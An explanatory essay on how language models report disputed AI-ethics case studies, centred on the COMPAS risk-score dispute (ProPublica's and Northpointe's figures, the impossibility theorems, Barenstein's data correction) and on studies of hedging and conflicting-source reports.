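# How language models report disputed case studies in AI ethics

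## What a disputed stylized fact is and what a faithful report of one contains

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and what its makers and users owe them. Much of the teaching and argument in the field relies on a few famous cases, including a risk score that American courts use, a study of face-analysis software and a recruiting tool that Amazon built. People usually retell several of these cases in a short form that omits a dispute, a limit or a later correction. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from text in which the short form is common, so they may repeat it when a user asks about one of the cases.

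One disputed stylized fact is that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do over their lifetimes. The claim comes from a 2019 paper in which Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of several kinds of training. The five-car figure, 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, applied only to neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries many model designs to find a good one. The paper's estimate for its smallest training job was 26 pounds, about 24,000 times less. According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, one of the 2019 authors posted a table with the five-car estimate on Twitter, news outlets reported it, and readers took it for the footprint of AI training in general.

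The sentence about five cars is the popular version of this case, the one people usually repeat. The record is the 2019 paper and the replies and corrections that followed.

### Stylized facts

The economist Nicholas Kaldor coined the term "stylized fact" in a 1961 essay on economic growth. He argued that statistics come with so many snags and qualifications that nobody can summarize them accurately. A theorist should therefore be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail" and look for a hypothesis to explain the tendencies. *Stylised Facts* (Skidelsky, 2017) quotes the passage, including Kaldor's proviso that the theorist may do this "without necessarily committing himself on the historical accuracy" of the result. One of Kaldor's stylized facts was that labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of national income. His essay mentioned only two countries,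 the United States and Britain.

Kaldor was open about what he left out. *What are stylized facts?*, by Arroyo Abad and Khalifa, makes that openness part of its definition, requiring that the limits of the data behind a stylized fact be "known and explicit". Under this definition, neither making a spreadsheet error nor hiding one counts as stylizing. The five-car estimate met the condition in 2019, when specialists could read the assumptions next to the number, but no longer met it once people repeated the number without them.

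In AI ethics, the term "stylized fact" fits best in a looser sense, meaning a simplified statement of a finding that people repeat as settled, without the conditions under which it holds. A stylized fact is disputed if the record contains a reply, a limit or a correction that bears on the conclusion. This looser sense also covers stories about single events, whereas Kaldor had regularities in mind.

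Hirschman (2016), in *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences*, suggests that stylized facts spread easily partly because their key words have both a technical and an everyday meaning. To a sociologist using a particular survey, "race" means the answer to one of its questions, while a newspaper reader takes the word in its ordinary sense. "Bias" and "recognition" are ambiguous in the same way in AI ethics. Hirschman adds that anyone who singles out a regularity also claims that it deserves attention. That may be why a correction to a detail can sound like an attack on the concern behind it.

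### Why teaching and journalism produce them

Teachers have little time and want a case to illustrate a point. Allchin (2003), in *Scientific Myth-Conceptions*, examined five stories from biology lessons and found that their tellers, who mostly seemed honest, emphasised what they took to be the point and played down the rest. "Qualifications are lost," he writes. Textbooks show Bernard Kettlewell's peppered moths in two colours, with the dark ones surviving in sooty woods and the pale ones in clean woods. They leave out the moths of intermediate colour that Kettlewell also recorded, which in some places made up 40% or more of the total.

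The same habit appears in material about AI. In *AI Toolkit*, which presents lessons tried out in humanities courses at several American colleges, Ho, McErlean and colleagues (2025) write that the Gender Shades study revealed biases in "facial recognition software", though the study tested a slightly different kind of software. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on HR software, still lists Amazon's recruiting tool among the major reported incidents of discrimination in hiring.

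Journalists also simplify research findings, but often the press release they work from has already been simplified. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers they announced and with 668 news stories. In 33% of the releases on correlational research, the main claim was more strongly causal than the paper's. When a release overstated causation, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases misled reporters, but a gap this large makes it likely.

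News articles about AI's energy use contain few caveats. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption. Three quarters gave figures without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source, and 5% called for caution or transparency.

A fair number of scholars evidently do not check the original, although they could. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations with the works cited. The source did not fully support the claim in 16.9% of citations, and 8.0% of all citations were serious misreports. The rate has not improved since such research began in the 1980s. These figures are for medicine, and the rate in AI ethics may be higher or lower.

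### Six kinds of defect

Popular versions go wrong in different ways. Six cases from AI ethics show six kinds of defect:

- The parties disagree about which measure matters: COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.
- People moved a result to another task: Gender Shades.
- Later criticism weakened a result: the word analogy "man is to programmer as woman is to homemaker".
- A story rests on one report: Amazon's recruiting tool.
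- A number lost its scope: figures for the energy, carbon and water that AI uses.
- The event probably never happened: a military tank detector that supposedly learned to recognize the weather.

How to correct a report depends on what is wrong with it. *dsld* (2024), a paper on software for teaching statistics, notes that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, contested the findings of the news organization ProPublica, which then replied. "Experts disagree" is therefore a fair start for a report on COMPAS. Saying the same about the tank detector would suggest that somebody has good evidence for the event. That would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

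### Two senses of calibration

Researchers on fairness and researchers on language models both use the word "calibration", for unrelated things.

Score calibration is a fairness property of a risk score. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. In symbols, for every score *s* and any two groups A and B:

P(outcome | score = *s*, group A) = P(outcome | score = *s*, group B)

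Score calibration is one of the properties at issue in the COMPAS dispute. The score is calibrated at 7 if Black and white defendants who score 7 reoffend at the same rate, such as 60%.

Confidence calibration is a property of a language model, and groups of people do not come into it. Of the answers that the model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right:

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

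Calibration is a property of many answers, and a model can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and got 70% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### How a model comes by its answers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The model becomes likely to produce a sentence that thousands of pages repeat, whether or not it is true, while a qualification that appears on three pages has less effect. In post-training, they train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers or rewards, which shapes how it answers, including how readily it expresses doubt.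 A model may therefore have learned a qualification in pretraining and still leave it out of an answer because post-training favoured short, assured replies.

### Two objects of uncertainty

When a model answers "it is uncertain whether COMPAS is biased", the words could describe the model or the research. Those are separate matters.

A model's internal confidence is how strongly it holds to an answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models put doubt into words, describes it as a number between 0 and 1. Liu and Cohan (2026) estimate this number in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original one. If 10 in 100 do, the estimate is 0.9. Wording has faithful uncertainty if the degree of certainty it expresses matches the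 model's internal confidence.

The state of the evidence is how far the sources and experts on a question agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a formal scheme for reporting it. In the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, "confidence" in a finding depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) asked language models to rate claims about the climate on a similar scale, where "Very High" meant strong evidence and high consensus and "Low" meant inconclusive evidence and disagreement. Because these ratings describe the evidence rather than the model's own confidence, a model can be entirely sure that "Low" is the right rating.

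The same holds for disputes in AI ethics. A model can be 99% sure that a dispute exists, who takes part in it and what each side measured, while the disputed question stays open. It should describe the dispute without hedging and express doubt only about the open question. The opposite combination is dangerous, because a model that gives the popular version every time scores close to 1 on a test of repeated answers, however weak the evidence is. Its wording could match its confidence exactly and still misreport the field. Faithful uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good answer about a disputed case.

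### A standard for a faithful answer

A faithful answer about a disputed case does four things:

1. It says who found what. If nobody found anything, it says who told the story.
2. It keeps the scope of the finding, such as the task, the data, the place and the date.
3. It names the strongest reply.
4. It says which parts are settled and which are open.

*Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a checklist for people who write about research for policymakers, calls for a similar account of what the authors know, what they do not know, and how good the evidence is.

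Allchin's history of Kettlewell's moth experiments shows that such an answer can be short. In the 1950s, Kettlewell released marked moths in polluted woods near Birmingham and compared how well the dark and pale forms survived. His first paper had no data from clean woods, and ornithologists objected that birds did not eat these moths. Kettlewell then had the animal behaviourist Niko Tinbergen film birds eating them, and added results from unpolluted woods in Dorset. A short answer could say that the experiments were patchier than the textbooks suggest, but the essential conclusion survives.

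That last sentence matters most because someone who hears only that the famous version is flawed may well throw out the evidence too. Allchin describes a creationist author, Wells, who treated every gap between the textbook story and the experiments as a reason to do so.

### Why vague hedging fails

Confidently repeating the popular version fails the standard because it omits the scope and the reply. A vague hedge such as "This finding is debated and should be treated with caution" also fails. A model could use that sentence unchanged for COMPAS, the five cars or the tank detector. It omits the researchers, the scope and the reply, and it makes the settled parts seem as doubtful as the open ones. Unlike the popular version, it also gives the reader no claim to look up.

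Distinguishing between hedging phrases does not fix the approach, because a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges but rather little from which phrase it uses. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. The averages were close together, although confidence in single answers ranged from nearly 0 to 1. For most models, the ranking of phrases from less to more confident also became much less stable across question sets when the researchers left out sentences with no hedge. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Larger models did show several distinct levels of confidence, but within a narrow range.

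Developers might still prefer vague wording because they fear that openly admitting doubt would reduce trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that stating uncertainty lowers trust only slightly, and mostly when the writer uses words instead of a numerical range. The experiments dealt with uncertainty about facts and numbers in texts like news articles, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers would respond to an account of a dispute between experts.

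## The COMPAS risk score: two measures of fairness and one set of data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. The score is based largely on a questionnaire about the defendant's past arrests, housing, job, drug use and personality, and the criminal behaviour of friends and family. The questionnaire does not ask about race, as the philosopher Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe classes 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Courts in many parts of the United States consult the score when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole.

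Popular accounts of the COMPAS case say that an algorithm used in American courts is biased against Black defendants. Better-informed accounts often say instead that both sides of the dispute were right and that fairness is mathematically impossible. The second version is closer to the record but still leaves out a good deal.

### What ProPublica counted

The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica published the story *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Its headline called software that predicts future criminals "biased against blacks".

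The reporters used public records requests to get the scores of 11,757 defendants in Broward County, Florida, assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They searched county records for new arrests up to the end of March 2016. For the main analysis, they kept 7,214 people and recorded whether each had a new arrest within two years. They merged the medium and high scores into one high-risk group, so that each person had one of two labels and one of two outcomes.

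The economist Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reproduced the counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in the data:

| | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low risk | 990 | 532 |
| Black, high risk | 805 | 1,369 |
| White, low risk | 1,139 | 461 |
| White, high risk | 349 | 505 |

A false positive here is a person with a high-risk label and no new arrest. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a high-risk label, a false positive rate that ProPublica gave as 44.9%. For white defendants, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. Both differences favour white defendants, who were less often labelled high-risk when they had no new arrest and more often labelled low-risk when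 they did.

The story also reported that the score made mistakes about Black and white defendants "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways". Popular accounts usually leave out the similar error rates. Barenstein calculated that the label matched the outcome for 63.8% of Black defendants and 67.0% of white defendants.

### What Northpointe and others replied

Northpointe published a technical report on the same data. The company's summary, Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejects the charge of bias on two main grounds. One is "accuracy equity", meaning that the score predicts about equally well in both groups. The other is predictive parity, meaning that among people labeled high-risk, about the same share of each group is arrested again. In ProPublica's counts, that share was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

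ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same people but divided by different totals. Among Black defendants, 805 were labeled high-risk but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants who had no new arrest and got 45%. Northpointe divided by all Black defendants labeled high-risk, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the number was 349, and the same calculations give 23.5% and 41%. Black defendants are therefore at a large disadvantage by ProPublica's measure, and white defendants are at a small one by Northpointe's.

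Each calculation answers a reasonable question. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway, while a judge looking at a high score wants to know how often such scores are right.

In September 2016, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS, but they did favour risk scores for some decisions, and Lowenkamp worked for the federal office that had developed a similar score. They reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants.

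First they measured how well the score ranks people, using the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Random scores would give 0.5. For COMPAS, the probability was 0.70 among Black defendants and 0.69 among white defendants.

Then they tested score calibration, or whether a score means the same in both groups. They fitted a regression that predicted a new arrest from age, sex and the score, and added race to see whether it helped. It made no statistically significant difference, and neither did letting the effect of the score vary by race. The rates by risk level were also fairly close:

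| Risk level | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The match is approximate, with a six-point gap at the low level, but it is still good evidence that a COMPAS score meant about the same thing for both groups in Broward County, at least as a forecast of arrest.

### Why the measures come apart

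Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's are connected by a formula. It uses four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who have a new arrest. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.
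- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whose label was low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whose label was high risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* are arrested again, and the score correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct flags is *pN*(1 − FNR).

A fraction PPV of all flags are correct, and the rest are false alarms. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, so the total number of false alarms is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

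To get the false positive rate, divide the false alarms by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who have no new arrest. *N* cancels, which leaves:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts necessarily fit the formula. For Black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448. For white defendants, the factors are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 0.235.

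The formula is pure bookkeeping and holds for any score, good or bad. It is useful because it shows what happens when somebody fixes some of the quantities. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.51 and 0.39, the rates in ProPublica's data. Suppose also that the score treats them identically in two respects: PPV is 0.60 in both, and FNR is 0.35 in both. With 2,000 people in each group, the numbers work out like this:

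| | Base rate 0.51 | Base rate 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 1,020 | 780 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 663 | 507 |
| False alarms (two for every three correct flags) | 442 | 338 |
| People with no new arrest | 980 | 1,220 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The group with more arrests gets more flags and therefore more false alarms. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so its false alarm rate is higher. The rates differ by 17 points even though the score is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of people who are arrested again. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points.

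Closing this gap in false positive rates while keeping PPV at 0.60 in both groups would create a gap in false negative rates. For the first group's false positive rate to fall to 28%, its false negative rate would have to rise from 35% to 60%.

### What the theorems say

Chouldechova's theorem follows directly. If two groups have different base rates and a score satisfies predictive parity at some cut-off, then at that cut-off the groups must differ in their false positive rates, their false negative rates or both. The formula leaves an exception for a score that never raises a false alarm. PPV is then 1, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can match. (A score whose every flag is wrong escapes too, but nobody would want it.)

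Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and so on for every score.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
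3. Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Prediction is "perfect" if the available information determines whether the outcome will occur for every person.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. By conditions 2 and 3, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. By condition 1, each group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If *y* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If *y* is 1, then *x* must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

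Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. A score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the exceptions, so allowing small violations does not avoid the conflict. When base rates are equal, some score is guaranteed to meet all three conditions, but it may be one that gives everybody the same number, and a useful score may still fail them.

One theorem measures reliability by score calibration, which compares people with the same score, and the other by predictive parity, which compares everyone above a cut-off. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the flagged people in one group may have higher scores than those in the other. In Broward County, according to the tables of Flores and colleagues, 46% of flagged Black defendants were in the top category, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants. This helps to explain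 why 65% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants in their sample had a new arrest. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, say that even perfectly calibrated scores usually fail predictive parity under a single cut-off. They also use a stricter definition, which requires equal outcome rates across groups among people labelled low-risk too. In ProPublica's data, those rates were 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

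Specialists also mix these measures up. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) write in *The Pokémon Theorem* that Northpointe replied to ProPublica with calibration, but the title of Northpointe's report names accuracy equity and predictive parity. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, attributes to COMPAS's makers a sentence about calibration that Flores and colleagues wrote, so a reader who wants to check the reply would look in the wrong report.

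### What "both sides were right" leaves out

ProPublica itself supplied much of the educated summary that "both sides were right". Long quotes a follow-up story in which ProPublica's reporters described calibrated algorithms like COMPAS as "simultaneously fair and unfair". The arithmetic partly supports this, since Black defendants did have the higher false positive rate, high-risk labels were about equally reliable in both groups, and with those base rates no realistic score could have equalized every measure. But the summary also suggests that both sides had sound data and disagreed only about which measure to use.

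ProPublica's two-year data contained a sampling error. Determining that a person had no new arrest within two years requires two years of records after the person was scored. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so the sample should have included only people the county had scored by April 1, 2014. Barenstein found that ProPublica applied this cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. This added 998 people, all with new arrests. Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

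The correction affects the two sides unequally:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction does not change the false positive rates, which involve only people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly, so its main finding stands. Northpointe's figures change more. With the corrected data, a high-risk label was right about half the time for white defendants, and the gap in PPV between the groups grows from four points to six. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the error, although both had reanalysed the files. Barenstein thinks the error's practical importance may be limited, since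 nothing suggests that Northpointe made the same mistake when it built the score. But it matters to anyone who quotes the figures, because the base rates of 51% and 39% used in many explanations of the theorems, including the worked example above, come from the uncorrected file.

In the data used by both sides of this dispute, "reoffending" meant a new arrest, and as Barenstein points out, the number of arrests depends partly on how aggressively the police work. This weakens the case for calibration. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of the people with a score of 7 in each group are arrested again. If the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 75% in the other, the true rates of reoffending are 75% and 80%, so a score that is calibrated for arrests is miscalibrated for crimes. The error rates are also distorted, because a person rated high risk who reoffends without getting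 caught counts as a false positive. We cannot tell from the Broward data how large the effect was, or even its direction.

The cut-off matters less than ProPublica's critics argued. Flores and colleagues objected that the reporters had forced a three-level score into two levels by counting medium scores as high. In their own table, counting only scores of 8 and above as high lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio between the groups grows from about two to almost three. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher cut-off.

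Critics had a stronger case against ProPublica's regressions. One tested whether the score predicted new arrests differently by race, and the reporters treated a *p*-value of 0.0578 as a meaningful difference. The conventional threshold is 0.05, and Flores and colleagues would have required 0.001 in a sample of more than 10,000. Another regression asked whether Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants who were similar in age, sex and later arrests. Flores and colleagues replied that a higher average score does not indicate bias if it corresponds to a higher rate of arrest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose team tried to reverse-engineer the score, objected that if a regression wrongly assumes the score falls with age in a straight line, part of the effect of being young can look like an effect of race. These are good reasons not to cite the regressions as proof that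 COMPAS penalizes race, but they do not affect the false positive rates, which anyone can calculate from the table of counts.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This limits the finding, but Broward County did give these scales to people awaiting trial, so ProPublica tested the score as the county used it.

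The theorems show that certain statistical conditions cannot all hold when base rates differ, not that fairness is impossible. Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Their theorem also applies to risk estimates made by people, so it gives no reason to prefer a judge's hunch to a score. The conflict between these conditions was not new in 2016, since researchers on educational and employment tests had described it by the 1970s, as both Long and Matsui Smola and Smola point out.

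More recent work relaxes the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a weaker form of calibration that keeps some of its attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates in some nontrivial cases. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much predictive signal a model must lose to reach a given degree of approximate fairness, and find that the loss grows with the gap in base rates. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because the model can always fail another criterion, so passing every test in the COMPAS dispute would not establish that a score is fair.

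### Do unequal false positive rates measure unfairness?

"Both sides were right" takes for granted that both sides were measuring fairness. Some philosophers deny it.

Long argues that false positive rates are the wrong measure of fairness. Any procedure that acts on predictions exposes people to the risk of a mistaken decision. In his view, a fair procedure gives everyone's interests their proper weight by setting the right cut-off for how likely a new arrest must be before detention is justified. That cut-off should apply to everyone in the same way, which requires calibrated scores.

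Long points out that with a calibrated score and unequal base rates, equal false positive rates require different cut-offs for Black and white defendants. At some score, the court would then detain a white defendant and release a Black defendant who was equally likely to have a new arrest. He illustrates the statistics with a caving trip that excludes people over six feet tall and uses stride length to predict height. Men are taller on average, so a calibrated prediction wrongly excludes a larger share of the men who would have fitted (40 of 80, compared with 20 of 100 women), even though it does not overestimate anyone's height for being a man.

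Long adds a variation in which a high score brings money instead of jail. If officials then insisted on equal false positive rates, Black defendants would need a higher score than white defendants to get the money. A principle of fairness looks doubtful if it helps a group in one setting and hurts it in the other when the scores and the people are the same. Long thinks that attention to false positive rates distracts from other injustices, and he does not conclude that courts use COMPAS fairly.

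Hedden goes further, arguing that none of eleven proposed statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of his argument, everyone in two rooms holds a weighted coin stamped with its chance of heads. An algorithm reads the stamp and predicts heads whenever heads is likelier than tails. In the first room, half of the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. The expected share of heads is half in both rooms, so their base rates are equal. Yet among people whose coins land tails, the algorithm will have predicted heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm doesn't use information about which room a person is in, so it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly.

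Predictive parity also fails in this example, since a prediction of heads is right 90% of the time in one room and 60% in the other. The same is true of predictions of tails, so accuracy equity fails too. If Hedden is right, he has undercut both of Northpointe's defences as well as ProPublica's accusation, leaving only the calibration test that Flores and colleagues ran.

One of several replies to Hedden is that the coins are too easy a case, because the algorithm is given each person's true chance. COMPAS has only a questionnaire, and its errors may fall more heavily on people whom the questionnaire describes badly. Another reply, summarized for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, contends that his argument does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that the criteria he rejects may even be necessary for some of them. Hedden himself allows that unequal error rates can be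 evidence of unfairness, though not unfairness in themselves. This is a significant concession, because evidence of a problem is roughly what a newspaper investigation can hope to find.

Chouldechova gives a different reason to care about error rates, which is that they determine who the mistakes harm. If a low-risk label led to a penalty of two months and a high-risk label to one of twelve, then on ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who will have no new arrest would serve on average 2.1 months longer than white defendants who will have none. This is the ten-month difference between the penalties multiplied by the 21-point difference in false positive rates. Long can correctly answer that each of them faced the same rule at the same level of risk, but the extra months are also real. Which of these facts matters more is a moral question that further analysis of the Broward data won't settle.

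Kleinberg and colleagues take a middle position that seems sensible. They write that a risk tool clearly has to be calibrated, but that it may still be important to know that it fails the other conditions.

The use of arrests as a substitute for crimes is a problem for every side of this argument. Long and Hedden defend calibration, which can only be checked against a reliable record of outcomes. Without such a record, nobody has shown that COMPAS passes this test, which nearly all sides accept.

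### How scholars cite the case

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed 526 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and AIES, the two leading conferences on AI ethics. ProPublica's study was among the works these papers cited most often. The analysis found that many of the papers citing it mentioned the study or its dataset only superficially, then typically proposed a way to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most of these did not ask what it means to "reoffend" in a society that treats some people as likelier criminals than others, and many did not ask how the dataset came about.

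Birhane and colleagues give no count for this part of their survey, so "many" and "most" are their judgment. They read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each paper, and could have missed comments on the data elsewhere. They name two exceptions, one of them a study of racial bias in arrest data. Their complaint also differs from Northpointe's and Long's. They think researchers who try to perfect the score help maintain a punitive system, and that the people the score affects should have a say.

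Still, their findings about the dataset fit Barenstein's account. He describes ProPublica's file as perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and as far as he knew, nobody had pointed out the 998 extra people before he did in 2019. A simple histogram of the dates on which the county scored people reveals them. Researchers tested new definitions of fairness on the file for three years, but either didn't draw that histogram or didn't report what it showed.

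### A short answer

An answer that meets the four-part standard (who found what, with what scope, against what reply, and what is settled) has to pick from all this. It can leave out the regressions and the names of the theorems. It needs both sets of figures, the fact that they concern arrests in one county, and the correction. For example:

In 2016 ProPublica studied COMPAS scores for about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score, which made them false positives. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that medium and high scores were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received them were arrested again. The economist Matias Barenstein later found an error in ProPublica's data.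 Correcting it lowers Northpointe's figures to 55% and 49% and leaves ProPublica's unchanged. The false positive rates do differ, and it is also settled that when groups have different arrest rates, a score that produces some false positives cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates. People still disagree about whether unequal error rates make a score unfair, and arrest records cannot show how well a score predicts crime.

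## How models answer when sources or experts disagree

A good answer about COMPAS reports two sets of figures, explains why they differ and leaves the moral question open. No published study appears to have tested whether language models answer this way. Researchers have used the COMPAS data to test how accurately and fairly models predict new arrests, but that doesn't show how models describe the dispute over the score. No one seems to have tested models on the other five cases either.

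A direct test would not be hard to build. The tester would ask models open questions such as "Is COMPAS biased?" and check each answer against the four-part standard for a faithful answer. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence has to come from tests on other subjects, such as health, biology and public policy. Each covers only part of the problem, and a good answer about COMPAS would score badly on some of them.

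### Reports written from conflicting documents

Chatbots often search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. On a disputed subject, those pages disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how far a model's answer takes the disagreement into account. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
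3. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

The main score is the share of an answer's claims that are conflicted, so lower is better. An answer with six claims, four of them conflicted, scores 0.67. The same answer would get full marks on older measures, which count a claim as supported if any document supports it.

A model can lower its score by qualifying its claims. For example, the claim that everyone should get vaccinated conflicts with a document about people with severe allergies. If the claim mentions that exception, the document supports part of it, which is enough to lower the score.

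To test models, Liu and colleagues took 100 questions on which web pages disagree, of the kind "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" They gave three models the conflicting pages and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. Some prompts did not mention disagreement, some briefly advised the model to be cautious and hedge, and some gave detailed rules about attributing claims and pointing out conflicts. The average share of conflicted claims hardly changed:

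| Model | No advice | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

About half the claims in a typical report therefore conflicted with at least one document, and their wording did not allow for the disagreement. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may also partly explain the lack of improvement. A model that follows the detailed rules may write "A reports X; B reports Y". The method can split that sentence into two claims and count both against the report, because each source contradicts the claim taken from the other.

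A method that looks for contradictions between documents has a serious problem with a case like COMPAS, because the two sides mostly agree on the data. Suppose a model has ProPublica's story and Northpointe's reply in front of it. If it writes "COMPAS is biased against Black defendants", the method will rightly mark the claim as conflicted. If it writes that ProPublica calls COMPAS biased and Northpointe calls it fair, the method could rate the answer just as badly. But if it gives only ProPublica's false positive rates and never mentions Northpointe, it could get a perfect score, because Northpointe did not dispute the counts and no document contradicts them.

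A model can also give an incomplete answer when its source is balanced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which a search might return, sets out ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply and concludes, "Both were right." A model that copied this conclusion would acknowledge both sides but omit Barenstein's correction.

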